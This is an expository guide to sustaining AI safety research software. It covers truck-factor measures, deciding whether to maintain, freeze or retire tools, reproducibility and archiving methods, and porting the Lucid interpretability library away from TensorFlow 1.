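Repository histories record who changed the code, but people can be essential to a project in other ways. Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, asked 269 engineers which activities matter most for creating and sharing knowledge about a project. Commits came first, followed by code reviews and then issue discussions. The paper also describes an earlier comparison of algorithms on 35 open-source projects, in which the 2016 algorithm did slightly better than the others. But in about a third of the projects, some of the key people had contributed mainly through work such as reviews, documentation and discussion.

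Jabrayilzade and colleagues tried to fix this by adding reviews and meetings to the degree of authorship and letting each contribution lose half its weight in about five months. They tested the result on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, by comparing it with developers' own estimates. The average error fell only slightly, from 5.80 people to 5.46, and remained large. Only 14 developers took part and review data were often missing, so the test doesn't rule out a larger benefit. The algorithms also found only 39% of the people the developers named as essential.

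Most engineers in the survey also thought that a project would be in trouble before 20% of its files had lost all their authors, a stricter threshold than the 2016 algorithm's 50%. With a 20% threshold, the 40-file library again has a truck factor of 1, even after the second developer's 90 changes, because the founder's departure still leaves 16 files (40%) without an author.

Counts of who has edited each file don't measure knowledge of the research, which is their most serious omission for safety tools. Someone who has updated the imports in a file nine times may count as one of its authors without knowing why it rescales a model's activations before analyzing them. When a newly converted model gives slightly different outputs from the original, a maintainer has to judge whether the cause is harmless rounding or a mistake in the conversion. Someone maintaining an evaluation harness has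 to know why it scores partial refusals as it does. If the only person who knows these things leaves, the others may keep the software running without noticing that its results have become wrong.

Reviews spread some of this knowledge. An automated check of lm-evaluation-harness in August 2025 found approvals on 22 of 30 recent changes, so a second person had at least looked at most of them. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read the changes carefully or only glanced at them.

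Release credentials are easier to check. A library can have several capable developers and still be unable to ship a fix if one absent person holds the only account that can publish it. By 2025, 128 people had committed code to HELM and 155 had opened pull requests for Inspect, but PyPI, the index from which users install Python packages, listed two maintainers for each. Both repositories contain an automated publishing workflow, so other people with enough access on GitHub may be able to start a release. A project can also depend on one person for access to the account that stores its trained sparse autoencoders, or for the API keys that its tests use.

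### Code written by AI

All these measures assume that people understand the code they commit. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, examined how truck factors would change if that were only partly true. They searched GitHub for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations and compared the code in the conversations with the lines developers added. On average, the developers had copied 39% of the code.

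They then ran a simulation on 24 well-known projects. For each developer, they picked a random 10% of files and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to them, as if ChatGPT had written those lines. They recalculated the truck factor and repeated the process for 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of files. Because the 2016 formula counts changes but ignores their size, they replaced it with a "degree of expertise", which is based on lines added, who created the file, the file's length and the time since the developer last changed it.

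Of the 120 recalculated truck factors, 86 fell, by a median of two developers, and one rose. The largest projects had the largest drops. The truck factor of the web framework Laravel fell from 212 to 173 when half the files were affected, while that of Vue, a smaller project, stayed at 2 throughout.

The simulation shows that the measure is sensitive to AI-written code, but not how much understanding developers have lost. Cury and Avelino plausibly assumed that people learn less from code they copy, but their simulation gave developers no credit at all for copied lines, which underestimates what developers learn when they read and test the code before committing it. On the other hand, the copying rate comes from links collected in November 2024, when developers were mostly pasting from a chat window. Coding agents now write and commit whole files, so the share of code that no person has written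 is much higher in some projects.

If one person has made every commit to a small safety library, the 2016 algorithm returns a truck factor of 1 whether that person wrote each line or accepted everything an agent proposed. In the second case, 0 might be more accurate, since nobody understands the code even before anyone leaves. Agents can also raise the truck factor. Every agent-written change committed under a developer's name adds 0.164 to that developer's score for the file, and an agent that commits from its own account may itself count as an author. Anyone calculating a truck factor today should first remove automated accounts, and should treat a recent burst of commits as weak evidence of expertise.

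### Testing the dependence directly

In a small project, asking people is quicker and more accurate than any of these calculations. Two of the engineers Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed thought teams of fewer than about six to eight people have little need for an algorithm, because members can already see who knows what. Most safety libraries are that small. Someone deciding whether to rely on one can ask its maintainers who besides the founder has published a release, and who last added support for a new model without the founder's help.

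A maintainer can go further by asking a colleague to fix a reported fault, add a new model and publish a minor release, and then not answering questions about the project for two weeks. The colleague will probably get stuck somewhere, perhaps on a missing password or an undocumented scoring rule, and the maintainer will still be there to help.

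## Deciding which code to maintain, freeze or retire

A tool that depends on one person is not always worth rescuing. Its owners can maintain it, freeze it or retire it. Freezing means keeping one exact version available, along with everything needed to run it, and making no further changes. Retiring means telling people not to use the tool for new work. Owners can also freeze a copy of a retired tool so that others can still check old results.

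Five questions settle most cases.

1. Who depends on the code now? If nobody does, freeze it.
2. Could they switch to something else? If switching is cheap, retire the code and help them move.
3. Do researchers still use the method? If they only need to check old results, freeze it.
4. Would an out-of-date version give false assurance? If so, freezing alone is not safe, and the owners must either maintain the tool or retire it publicly.
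5. Is anyone able to do the work? If not, maintenance isn't an option, whatever the other answers are.

### Finding out who uses it

The best evidence is a list of downstream projects. Package indexes can supply part of it, but they miss most research use, because few people publish the notebook behind a paper as a package. Searching public code for the line that imports the library finds some of the rest.

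Download counts are much less reliable. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) ranked Python packages by downloads and by their importance in the dependency network. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. PyPI stopped offering its own download statistics partly because automated downloads and caching distort them. One project whose tests reinstall a library after every commit can generate more downloads than a hundred researchers who each install it once.

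Citations show that a tool mattered, but they arrive late, and many papers cite a tool's paper only for the idea. To estimate current use, a maintainer can take the 20 most recent citing papers that published code and count how many import the tool.

Most forks are copies that nobody has changed since making them. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* to closing open-source projects recommends looking for recently updated forks and asking their owners whether they still use the software. An updated fork often belongs to someone who is repairing their own copy, work that shared maintenance would make unnecessary. New issues and pull requests are also signs of use.

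GitHub stars are a misleading measure of current use because users rarely remove them, so the total keeps growing after people have moved on, as it did for CleverHans. People also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Most promoted short-lived malware, but some promoted AI and language-model repositories. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even genuine stars correlate only moderately with use.

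### Whether users could switch

Developers often stop maintaining software because something better has arrived. In the survey behind *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), 30 developers had given up because a stronger competitor appeared, and the same number had lost interest. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on detecting abandoned software, cites another survey in which the two most common reasons for archiving a project were that alternatives had replaced it and that it had evolved into a successor.

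Users may not switch even when a good alternative exists. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a study of npm, the JavaScript package index, in which most projects that relied on an abandoned package never removed or replaced it. The owner of a safety tool can measure how hard it is to switch by moving one typical experiment to the alternative, timing the work and comparing the results. If the results differ and nobody can explain why, the alternative isn't ready to replace the tool yet.

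A method can also become less popular, as sparse autoencoders have. Recent papers are the best guide to whether a method is still in use, but researchers may need an old method as a baseline for a new one. A frozen version is usually enough for that, unless they have to run the baseline on new models.

### When an old evaluation misleads

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons to stop using a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Models may score so close to the maximum that further gains mean little, or they may have memorized the questions. The task may no longer matter, or the answer key may be wrong. One review of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A model could lose marks for correct answers to such questions, which makes them a poor test for dangerous biological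 knowledge.

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, so maintainers have to judge how much error is too much. They can check a tool by running it on a current model and grading 50 of the replies by hand. If the tool's grades often differ from the human ones, it shouldn't be used to produce safety scores, even if it has few users. The owners may be able to save part of a benchmark by removing leaked questions or correcting the answers, then publishing it under a new version number. If the task is obsolete, they usually have to retire the whole benchmark.

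### Underproduction

A funder who can support only a few tools needs a way to compare candidates. *Underproduction* (Champion and Hill, 2021) proposes looking for "underproduced" software, meaning software whose quality lags behind its importance. The paper's leading example is OpenSSL, which protects most encrypted web connections. In early 2014, shortly before the announcement of a serious flaw called Heartbleed, OpenSSL had four core developers, all volunteers.

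Champion and Hill's method has five steps: assemble a collection of comparable software, choose a measure of quality, choose a measure of importance, state how the two ought to be related, and measure how far each package departs from that. They applied it to 21,902 packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Quality was the speed at which maintainers resolved bugs, adjusted for severity. Importance was the number of installations among 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share this information. Ideally, a package would have the same rank on both measures. The underproduction score is:

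U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

Rank 1 means the fewest installations or the slowest repairs. A positive score means a package is more important than its upkeep suggests. The example below scores four tools from an invented collection of ten.

| Tool | Importance rank | Quality rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability library | 10 | 2 | 1.61 |
| Attack toolkit | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Evaluation harness | 9 | 9 | 0 |
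| Plotting package | 2 | 8 | −1.39 |

The library and the toolkit have the same score, although the library is the most important of the ten packages and the toolkit is in the middle. Because the score is a ratio, it reacts strongly to differences among the worst-maintained packages. It is therefore better to use the score to make a shortlist, then choose from that list by importance.

In Debian, at least 4,327 packages (about 20%) were underproduced, meaning their quality was low relative to their importance. Of the 30 with the highest scores, 19 were desktop tools, such as a power settings manager that has to work with many other parts of the system. Interpretability libraries are similar because they have to keep up with every new model architecture.

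The ranking is only relative, so some safety tools would score well even if all of them were badly maintained. Small tools are also hard to rank on bug reports alone because they receive so few. For a few dozen safety libraries, a funder could measure importance by the number of repositories that import each one, and quality by combining the time taken to fix faults with a test of whether the tool installs and works with a recent model.

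Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, found that packages with more contributors were more likely to be underproduced. In their largest model, each additional person who had uploaded a version was associated with about 23% higher odds of underproduction, and each additional year of age with about 15% higher odds. Maintenance by a team made no clear difference. The association with contributors may arise because troubled packages attract helpers, which a single snapshot can't rule out. Champion and Hill suggest that the best case is one dedicated person who doesn't look after many other packages. But that arrangement gives a truck factor of 1, so it may put the tool's survival at risk even if it is best for quality this year.

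### Comparing the costs

Suppose a shared interpretability library needs half an engineer-year of maintenance, about 110 working days. If nobody does this work, each user loses three days a year repairing a private copy. These numbers are invented.

| Users | Days lost without maintenance | Days spent on maintenance | Net saving in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 110 | 190 |
| 37 | 111 | 110 | 1 |
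| 20 | 60 | 110 | −50 |

Maintenance saves a net 190 days a year if the library has 100 users, but wastes 50 if it has only 20, who would do better to repair their own copies. The break-even point is 37 users, rising to 55 if maintenance prevents only two of the three days each user would otherwise lose.

A library with 20 users may still deserve some maintenance. If keeping it installable took 20 days of work a year and saved each user two days, it would save users 40 days in total. One user could also publish a repaired fork for the other 19.

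Users could also switch to a rival tool. If switching takes each user five days, 100 users will spend a total of 500 days once, about as much time as four and a half years of maintenance. With only 20 users, the total is 100 days, which is less than one year of maintenance, so retiring the library is probably the better choice.

The comparison leaves out wrong results, each of which could waste far more than three days. It also treats everyone's time as equally valuable and ignores who bears the burden. The 300 lost days are spread over 100 people who may never mention them, while the engineer's salary appears in one group's budget. A laboratory may therefore decline to maintain a library even when maintaining it would save the field a lot of time.

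### The case against maintaining much

Most code behind papers exists so that a reader can see exactly what the researchers did. The reader may need to open it only once, and it can do that job even if it doesn't run under next year's Python. A group that spent ten days a year on each of ten old repositories would use nearly half of one researcher's time, mostly on code that nobody was waiting for. Some software is also finished. In the 2017 survey, 17 developers considered their projects complete apart from occasional bug fixes.

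A few shared tools support a great many later results. Tsakpinis and colleagues modeled this dependence for 718,750 Python packages. They scored each package's recent maintenance from 0 to 10, then modeled raising the score to 10 or cutting it to 0. They defined a package's impact as the change in its score multiplied by the number of packages affected, which included the package itself and all those that depend on it directly or through others. About 80% of the impact came from 730 packages, 0.1% of the total. Individual accounts, rather than organizations, owned the repositories of 311 of them.

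The model crudely treats every dependent package as equally important, and safety libraries are probably too specialized for many to be among the 730. But the model is good evidence against spreading support thinly across many packages. Developers who had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors owned 20,433 packages, yet these accounted for only 28% of the possible improvement.

A research group should usually freeze the code behind its papers and maintain only the one or two tools that other people build on. Infrastructure outlasts publication-specific code, which suggests that many developers already work this way.

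### Retiring a project well

Owners often let a project lapse without telling anyone. In *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed developers of inactive packages that had no deprecation notice, and 75.4% did not plan to publish one. Of the users they surveyed, 89.5% wanted to be told. Only 118 developers and 106 users replied, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between what users want and what developers plan to do is very large.

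Deprecation notices seem to help. In the same study, packages with a notice had about 17% fewer unanswered issues than similar inactive packages without one, and gained fewer new dependents. But a notice in a README doesn't reach everyone. At least six months after the announcement, two-thirds of the surveyed users did not know they relied on a deprecated package.

The following procedure combines advice from several guides.

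1. **Ask first.** Contact the contributors and known users, since one of them may want to take over. CHAOSS suggests six months as a starting point for the warning period when people still use the software.

2. **Write the notice.** Put it at the top of the README, with the date and the reason. Littauer, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job*, point out that users value a plain statement such as "the funding ended" but can rarely find one. Add which models and package versions the tool last worked with. For an evaluation, explain how to interpret scores that people have already published.

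3. **Name alternatives.** Only 8.7% of the deprecation notices that Zhong and colleagues found did this. Mention any differences in results as well. Dampfkraft's *How to Deprecate a PyPI Package* describes a final release that automatically installs the successor in place of the old package. This is convenient for a renamed package, but risky for a research tool if the successor calculates anything differently.

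4. **Publish a final tagged release.** A tag is a permanent label on one commit, so that everyone can refer to the same version. Merge finished fixes that pass the tests, and remove passwords and keys. CHAOSS also recommends going through every open issue, while Third Bit's *Deliberate Closure* advises against sorting bugs or adding tests. Someone with a week left in the job should follow Third Bit and list the known serious faults in the notice.

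5. **State a policy on forks.** Check that the repository has an open license, without which others may not be free to reuse the code. State whether a fork may keep the project's name, whether the owner will link to it, and whom to ask about taking over the package on PyPI. A sensible rule is to link to a fork once it has published a working release and named a maintainer.

6. **Archive the repository and the package.** PyPI (2025) blocks new uploads to an archived project, so the final release has to come first. People can still install the old versions, and the owner can reverse the decision. PyPI (2025) now also passes a project's status to installers in a form they can read automatically, which lets them warn users who never look at the README.

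If the owner has disappeared, nobody else can archive the project. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that government bodies, industry groups or public-interest organizations publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use, with reasons and a way for developers to appeal. Appeals matter because whoever compiles a list might have a competing benchmark, or a model that scored badly on the listed one.

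### Sorting typical safety software

These are starting points, and the number of current users can change any of them.

| Software or data | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability library that many current projects import | Maintain | One repair saves many private ones, and new models need support |
| Evaluation harness that informs release decisions | Maintain | Outdated scoring can make a dangerous model look safe; retire it if nobody can check the scores |
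| Attack toolkit for testing current defenses | Maintain | Resisting only old attacks is weak evidence of safety |
| Scripts and notebooks behind one paper | Freeze | Readers need the version that produced the results |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on an older open-weight model | Freeze | The model's weights no longer change, so the files still match it |
| Fellowship prototype with no outside users | Freeze | Upkeep would benefit nobody at present |
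| Benchmark whose answers models have memorized | Retire | New scores mislead, though researchers need a copy to interpret old ones |
| Training environment with a working successor, such as Safety Gym | Retire | New users should start with the successor |
| Online demonstration of an old result | Retire | It needs hosting and security fixes; a recording can replace it |

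## Freezing code so that a published result can be rerun

Freezing a paper's code lets other people rerun its results years later, but this often conflicts with using the method on newer models. Suppose a 2024 paper reports how often a model complies with harmful requests after researchers have altered its internal activity. Anyone checking that figure needs the same model and the 2024 versions of the interpretability library and its dependencies. Those versions may not load a model released last month, and a newer library may change the old figure. It is best to leave the frozen version alone and do new work in a separate copy. Rerunning the old experiment in that copy shows whether the updates have changed its results.

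Even a correct rerun may not match the published result to the last digit. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and many experiments also involve random sampling. Authors should say how large a difference they consider normal.

### Tags and lockfiles

The least a researcher can do is tag the commit that produced the results, which takes a minute. A tag is supposed to be permanent, but *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (Courtès, Sample and colleagues, 2024) points out that the repository's owner can move it to a different commit. The paper reporting the results should therefore also give the commit's full identifier, which Git calculates from the code and its history. Neither the tag nor the identifier helps if the owner deletes the repository.

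A tag covers only the project's own code, and pinning exact version numbers usually covers only the packages that the code imports directly. A lockfile lists the exact version of every installed package, usually with a checksum, which is a short string calculated from a file and used to detect any later change to it. Tools such as uv, Poetry and Pixi write lockfiles automatically, so using one from the start of a project takes almost no extra work. Creating a lockfile later is much harder, and old notebooks often still fail to run after their old library versions are restored.

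Fischer, Vollprecht and colleagues (2025) claim in *Pixi* that their tool's lockfiles can recreate an environment "bit-for-bit". That is true only while the packages are available, because a lockfile contains their names and checksums but not the packages. Fischer and colleagues list packages being removed from indexes as a persistent problem in scientific software. According to Courtès and colleagues, PyPI has kept old releases so far but does not commit to keeping them. Nightly builds, the unfinished versions that some projects publish every day, are a worse choice for a paper because their hosts often delete them.

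Courtès and colleagues measured how quickly source code disappears. They tried to download the source of every package in five past releases of Guix, a collection of free software, from its original address. About a year after release, 3.6% of the files were missing or had changed, and after almost five years the figure was 8.5%. Losing one file can disable many programs. For example, an old version of OpenJDK, which runs Java software, was no longer at its original address, and 184 other packages depended on it.

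A simple precaution is to download every package in the lockfile and keep the files with the code. The files can take up several gigabytes for a project that uses a graphics processor, and they will work only with the operating system and version of Python they were downloaded for.

### Zenodo and Software Heritage

Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, stores a copy of the code away from GitHub and gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite. A deposit takes a few minutes. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) deposited version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* in May 2026 as a 10.8 MB zip file.

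A deposit preserves only the files uploaded to it. The release notes for version 0.4.12 list corrected dataset addresses for two tests, TruthfulQA and BLiMP, so an older copy of the harness may try to load their questions from the wrong address. The new version can also send questions to models from more than 100 companies, none of which are included in the zip file. A DOI doesn't ensure that code will run, either. All the replication packages that Trisovic and colleagues tested had DOIs, but most of the R files in them crashed.

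Software Heritage aims to archive all public source code. By early 2024 it held more than 17 billion unique files from over 250 million projects. It copies code from GitHub, PyPI and other sites automatically, and anyone can submit a particular repository for archiving through its free Save Code Now service. It stores the full commit history, which a zip file of one release usually leaves out. Each item has an identifier, called a SWHID, calculated from its contents, so users can check that they have the right code.

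The Software Heritage archive may not have copied a repository's latest commit, or may have missed the repository altogether. Courtès and colleagues warn that anyone can turn a Git commit's identifier into a valid SWHID whether or not the archive has the commit, so authors should look up their SWHID in the archive before printing it. Preparing a large repository for download can take from minutes to days. The archive also preserves source code rather than a working installation, and trained weights hosted on another site can still disappear.

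### Containers and graphics drivers

A container image is a file that holds a program together with Python, its packages and most of the operating system files it needs. It keeps working after a package index drops an old build, because the packages are already installed. Building one may take an afternoon, and an image with graphics software often takes up several gigabytes. Authors should deposit the image itself, since the online registries that distribute images may delete them.

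They should also keep the Dockerfile, the recipe for building the image, but it is a poor substitute for the image itself. Many Dockerfiles install whatever versions are current when the image is built, so the same file may produce different software next year. The finished image keeps the versions fixed, but Courtès and colleagues object that its users can't really tell what software they are running or try out variations on it. This may not matter much for checking one number, but someone who suspects a mistake will want to change the code.

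A container image does not include the graphics driver, the software that lets the operating system control the graphics processor, so the container relies on the driver of the machine that runs it. A newer driver can usually run older graphics software, but a new generation of processors may need instructions that an old build of PyTorch doesn't contain. The container then starts normally and fails at its first calculation on the graphics processor. Replacing PyTorch may fix this, but the environment is no longer the one that produced the result. Authors can reduce the risk by naming the processor and driver they used, and by including a small example that runs without a graphics processor.

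### Guix

Guix is also a package manager, meaning a program that installs other software, and it takes a stricter approach than pip or Conda. It is a functional package manager, which treats each package as the output of a calculation whose inputs are the source code, the build instructions and all the dependencies. If the inputs are the same, the result should be the same too. *Reproducing software environments* (2021) explains that a researcher needs to keep only two small files. A manifest lists the packages, and a channels file records the exact revision of Guix. Another user can then rebuild the environment with one command:

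`guix time-machine -C channels.scm -- package -m manifest.scm`

If a package's source has disappeared from its original address, Guix looks for it in the Software Heritage archive. Courtès and colleagues found 94% of the source files for the January 2024 package collection there, compared with 72% for the May 2019 collection. People who rebuild an environment with Guix can inspect every part of it and change one package while leaving the rest alone, which a container's users cannot do.

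The main drawback of Guix is that researchers have to learn an unfamiliar system. It also suits much AI research badly. Guix offered nearly 30,000 packages in 2024, but someone has to write a package definition for any Python library that isn't among them. Its official collection contains only free software, so it excludes CUDA, the proprietary software that most AI code uses to run on Nvidia's processors.

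Guix can also fail to rebuild old software. Guix's *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* describes an attempt to rebuild software from 2019 about five years later. Prebuilt packages were no longer available, so Guix had to build them from source, and some builds failed because of the date. OpenSSL's tests, for example, used security certificates that had expired. Some versions of Python would not build on a newer Intel processor. The developers got around these problems by using a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that imitated an older processor and had its clock set to January 2020.

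Reported results are much better for Nix, the system that pioneered this approach. According to an abstract quoted in the mailing list thread *Rebuildling software years later*, researchers rebuilt 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old collection. Malka (2024), one of those researchers, explained in the thread that they had relied extensively on the Nix project's stored files. Those files are expensive to keep, and Nix's developers have had to consider deleting some of them. The result is good evidence that keeping built software works, but weaker evidence that people can do without stored copies.

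For most safety papers, a lockfile, a container image and two deposits of the source code are the practical choice. Guix is worth the effort for an analysis that runs on ordinary processors and that people may still want to check in five years.

### The Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge

The journal ReScience C, which publishes attempts to reproduce computational research, ran a *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* that invited researchers to rerun the code behind papers they had published before 2010. They had to use the original version, changing as little as they could, and run it on modern hardware and software where possible. Each entrant wrote a report on what it took, which other researchers reviewed. The organizers welcomed reports of failure and expected them to be the majority.

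ReScience C lists 22 reports in the special issue and marks only two as failed reproductions, one in astronomy and one in fluid dynamics. One of the organizers wrote in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020) that most participants had succeeded but "not without pain". For his own entry, he ran a 32-year-old program on a vintage Apple IIe. The invitation had warned of lost source code, missing libraries, compilers that needed reinstalling and authors who no longer remembered how to run their programs. Its list of resources included floppy disk readers and a computing museum.

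The 20 successes out of 22 don't measure how often old code can still be rerun, because entrants volunteered, chose their own papers and could draw on their own memories. K. W. Broman explains in *ten year reproducibility challenge* (2020) that he picked a 2003 genetics paper partly because its analyses seemed compact and quick to run. The organizers also discouraged reports that said only that the author had lost the code, which removed one of the most likely kinds of failure.

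The languages matter too. Five of the programs were in Fortran and four in C, both of which change slowly. Only one was in Python, which nearly all AI safety software uses. The challenge shows that small programs with few dependencies can last for decades if somebody keeps the source. A modern interpretability experiment that depends on a hundred packages and a particular graphics processor is much harder to rerun.

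Courtès used Guix to make his 2020 report on a backup system, one of the successful entries, easy to rerun. A few years later, Guix's developers found that expired certificates and similar problems prevented anyone from installing the software without setting back the computer's clock. In *A real-life test of long-term reproducibility*, Hinsen (2022) also reported that his first attempts to rebuild some old code with Guix had failed. A frozen environment therefore needs testing, perhaps once a year, while someone still knows how to repair it.

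### When the model is no longer available

None of these methods can preserve a commercial model that its owner withdraws or replaces. Even if the weights stay the same, the company may alter the model's replies by changing the hidden instructions or content filters around it. Some companies offer dated versions, which researchers should use instead of a name that always refers to the latest model, although these last only until the company retires them.

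If researchers save a model's replies, others can rerun most of an evaluation without the original model. An evaluation harness prepares the prompts, sends them to the model, grades each reply and combines the grades into a score. Only the second step needs the original model, so anyone with the saved replies can repeat the grading and scoring.

The essential record is a full transcript for each question, including any system instructions, tool calls, error messages and repeated attempts. Researchers should also save the individual grades, the exact model identifier, the company that served the model, the date and all the settings, such as the sampling temperature and length limit. If another commercial model did the grading, they also need its transcripts and a sample graded by hand, because that model will become unavailable too.

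Researchers can use saved scores and transcripts to correct some software errors but not others, as two fixes in version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness show. One fixed a function that returned an arbitrary value from a list of scores instead of the median. Anyone who had saved the individual scores could quickly recompute the median. The other fixed a fault that corrupted answer text containing brackets in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A researcher with saved transcripts could identify and exclude the damaged questions, but if the model is no longer available, nobody can find out how it would have answered the correct versions.

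The same limit applies to new hypotheses. A researcher who later suspects that a model behaved well because it recognized the test can search the transcripts for signs of this, but can't change the prompt and try again. It therefore helps to include at least one model with downloadable weights in every study. Someone can then rerun that part in full, which also tests whether the harness works as described.

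Storage is rarely an obstacle. A thousand questions with five replies each, at about 8 kilobytes per exchange, take up 40 megabytes. Long transcripts from AI agents may take up a thousand times as much, which is still manageable. Safety is a better reason for withholding files, since transcripts may contain working attacks or dangerous instructions, and published test questions can leak into training data. Researchers can deposit such files with restricted access and publish the checksum, so that later readers can confirm the files haven't been altered.

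### Checking results without rerunning them

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar approach for machine learning as a whole. They examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, using a language model to find each paper's repository and judge what it contained. They report that the share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025, but their detailed counts are more mixed. The table shows shares of the papers they downloaded, comparing 2025 with 2024 (or with 2023 for ICCV, which is held every two years).

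| Conference | Training code, before | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, before | Training or test code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
| ICLR | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Training code did become less common at every conference. The share with any code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML.

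Some of the decline may also be due to timing. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026. If they checked the repositories at about the same time, authors from ICCV in October and NeurIPS in December had had only weeks to release the code they had promised. Those two conferences show the largest falls in training code. Broken or wrongly identified links may also account for part of the change. At NeurIPS, 41% of the links the language model identified as code could not be copied in 2025, up from 25% the year before. Repeating the count in a year would help settle this.

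Hicsonmez and colleagues' argument doesn't depend much on the trend, because about half of the papers lack code either way. They would like everyone to share code and reject the excuse that the developer has left, since preparing the software is part of the developer's job. But they accept that some companies will refuse and that conferences are unlikely to force them. They therefore ask for evidence that reviewers can check without running the model. Authors would submit their experiment logs, the output files and the code that calculates the reported scores. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and run the scoring code on the outputs.

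In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring script took about 5 minutes, and checking a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. Checking a script is less work than rerunning an experiment, and it should catch honest mistakes in calculating and reporting results.

The check is much weaker against fraud. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the output files, and the check would also miss a model that had trained on the test data. For evaluations of commercial models, an independent researcher can partly remedy this while the model is still available by picking 20 questions at random, sending the same prompts and seeing whether the replies resemble the saved ones. This would make invented transcripts fairly easy to spot, but not small changes to the scores.

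### A checklist for the week of publication

Most of this work takes two or three days if the project already has a lockfile. It is much easier in the week of publication than a year later, when the author may have a different job.

1. Reserve a DOI on Zenodo, which allows this before the files are ready, so that the paper and the README can both include it.

2. Remove passwords and API keys from the code and its history, and add an open license.

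3. Write down how to reproduce each main result, with the command, the expected number, the normal variation and the running time. ReScience's *ten years author guidelines* asked entrants to describe the hardware and software they had originally used. Record these now, including the graphics processor and driver.

4. Collect the transcripts, model identifiers, settings and individual scores. Write one short script that recalculates the paper's main table from them without calling any model.

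5. Save copies of the datasets and trained weights, or record their exact versions and checksums if they are too large or their licenses forbid copying.

6. Build the container image from the lockfile and save it as a file.

7. Ask a colleague who did not work on the project to reproduce one number on a clean machine, using only the written instructions. Fix whatever stops them.

8. Tag the final commit and deposit the code, lockfile, results and image on Zenodo. Submit the repository to Save Code Now, and check a day or two later that Software Heritage has the right commit.

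9. Put the DOI, the full commit identifier and the SWHID in the paper. State in the README that the code is frozen, and say where new development will happen, if anywhere.

10. Download everything again from the deposit and run the short script once more, in case a file is missing.

Someone with only one day should do steps 2, 4 and 8 and skip the container image. A later researcher may be able to rebuild an environment with enough effort, but nobody can recover replies from a model that has been withdrawn.

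## Porting a tool after its framework is withdrawn

A frozen copy of a tool lets people check an old result, but it can't help someone who wants to use the same method on a current model. If the tool's framework has been withdrawn, somebody has to port the code to another framework. Interpretability researchers faced this problem with Lucid, a library for visualizing what image-recognition networks have learned.

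### What Lucid did

Chris Olah, Ludwig Schubert and others developed the Lucid library. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository, which is under the account of Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, to 25 January 2018. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid on behalf of Google's Brain team on 6 March in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They also released notebooks that ran with one click in Colab, Google's online service for running Python.

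Lucid implemented the method of *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and colleagues. To find out what a neuron in a trained network responds to, the method leaves the network alone and changes the image. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each part of the image would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the image to raise the activation, and repeats this up to several hundred times. If x is the image, a(x) the neuron's activation and η a small step size, the basic step is:

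x ← x + η∇a(x)

The plain version tends to produce grainy patterns that activate the neuron but mean nothing to a person. The documentation for Lucent, a later port of Lucid, describes two refinements that reduce these patterns. The program shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly at random before each step, and it stores the image as a sum of waves instead of as separate pixels.

Lucid depended on how TensorFlow 1 ran programs. According to TensorFlow's migration guide, users first had to describe the whole calculation as a graph and then run it in a session. Lucid loaded a finished model as a stored graph, replaced the normal input with an image it could adjust, and found the neuron's layer by name. It did not need the code that had built the model, which made it easier to offer one interface to 27 vision models. TensorFlow 2, which Google released in September 2019, normally runs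 each operation as soon as the program reaches it. By default, it has no stored graph for Lucid to modify, so porting Lucid required more than renaming a few functions.

### How Lucid lost TensorFlow 1

The README of *Lucid* warned that it did not support TensorFlow 2 and that its maintainers were volunteers "unable to provide significant technical support". Releases had already fallen behind the documentation. In *Importing custom model*, Shulk7 (2020) followed Lucid's wiki using version 0.3.8, from December 2018, and found that that release lacked a function the wiki relied on.

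Lucid also didn't list TensorFlow among its dependencies, because doing so could have disturbed a user's existing copy. As a result, pip could install Lucid beside TensorFlow 2 without an error, and the user would discover the conflict only when they ran something. A code sample in KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* checks for this with one line that stops the program unless TensorFlow's version number begins with 1.

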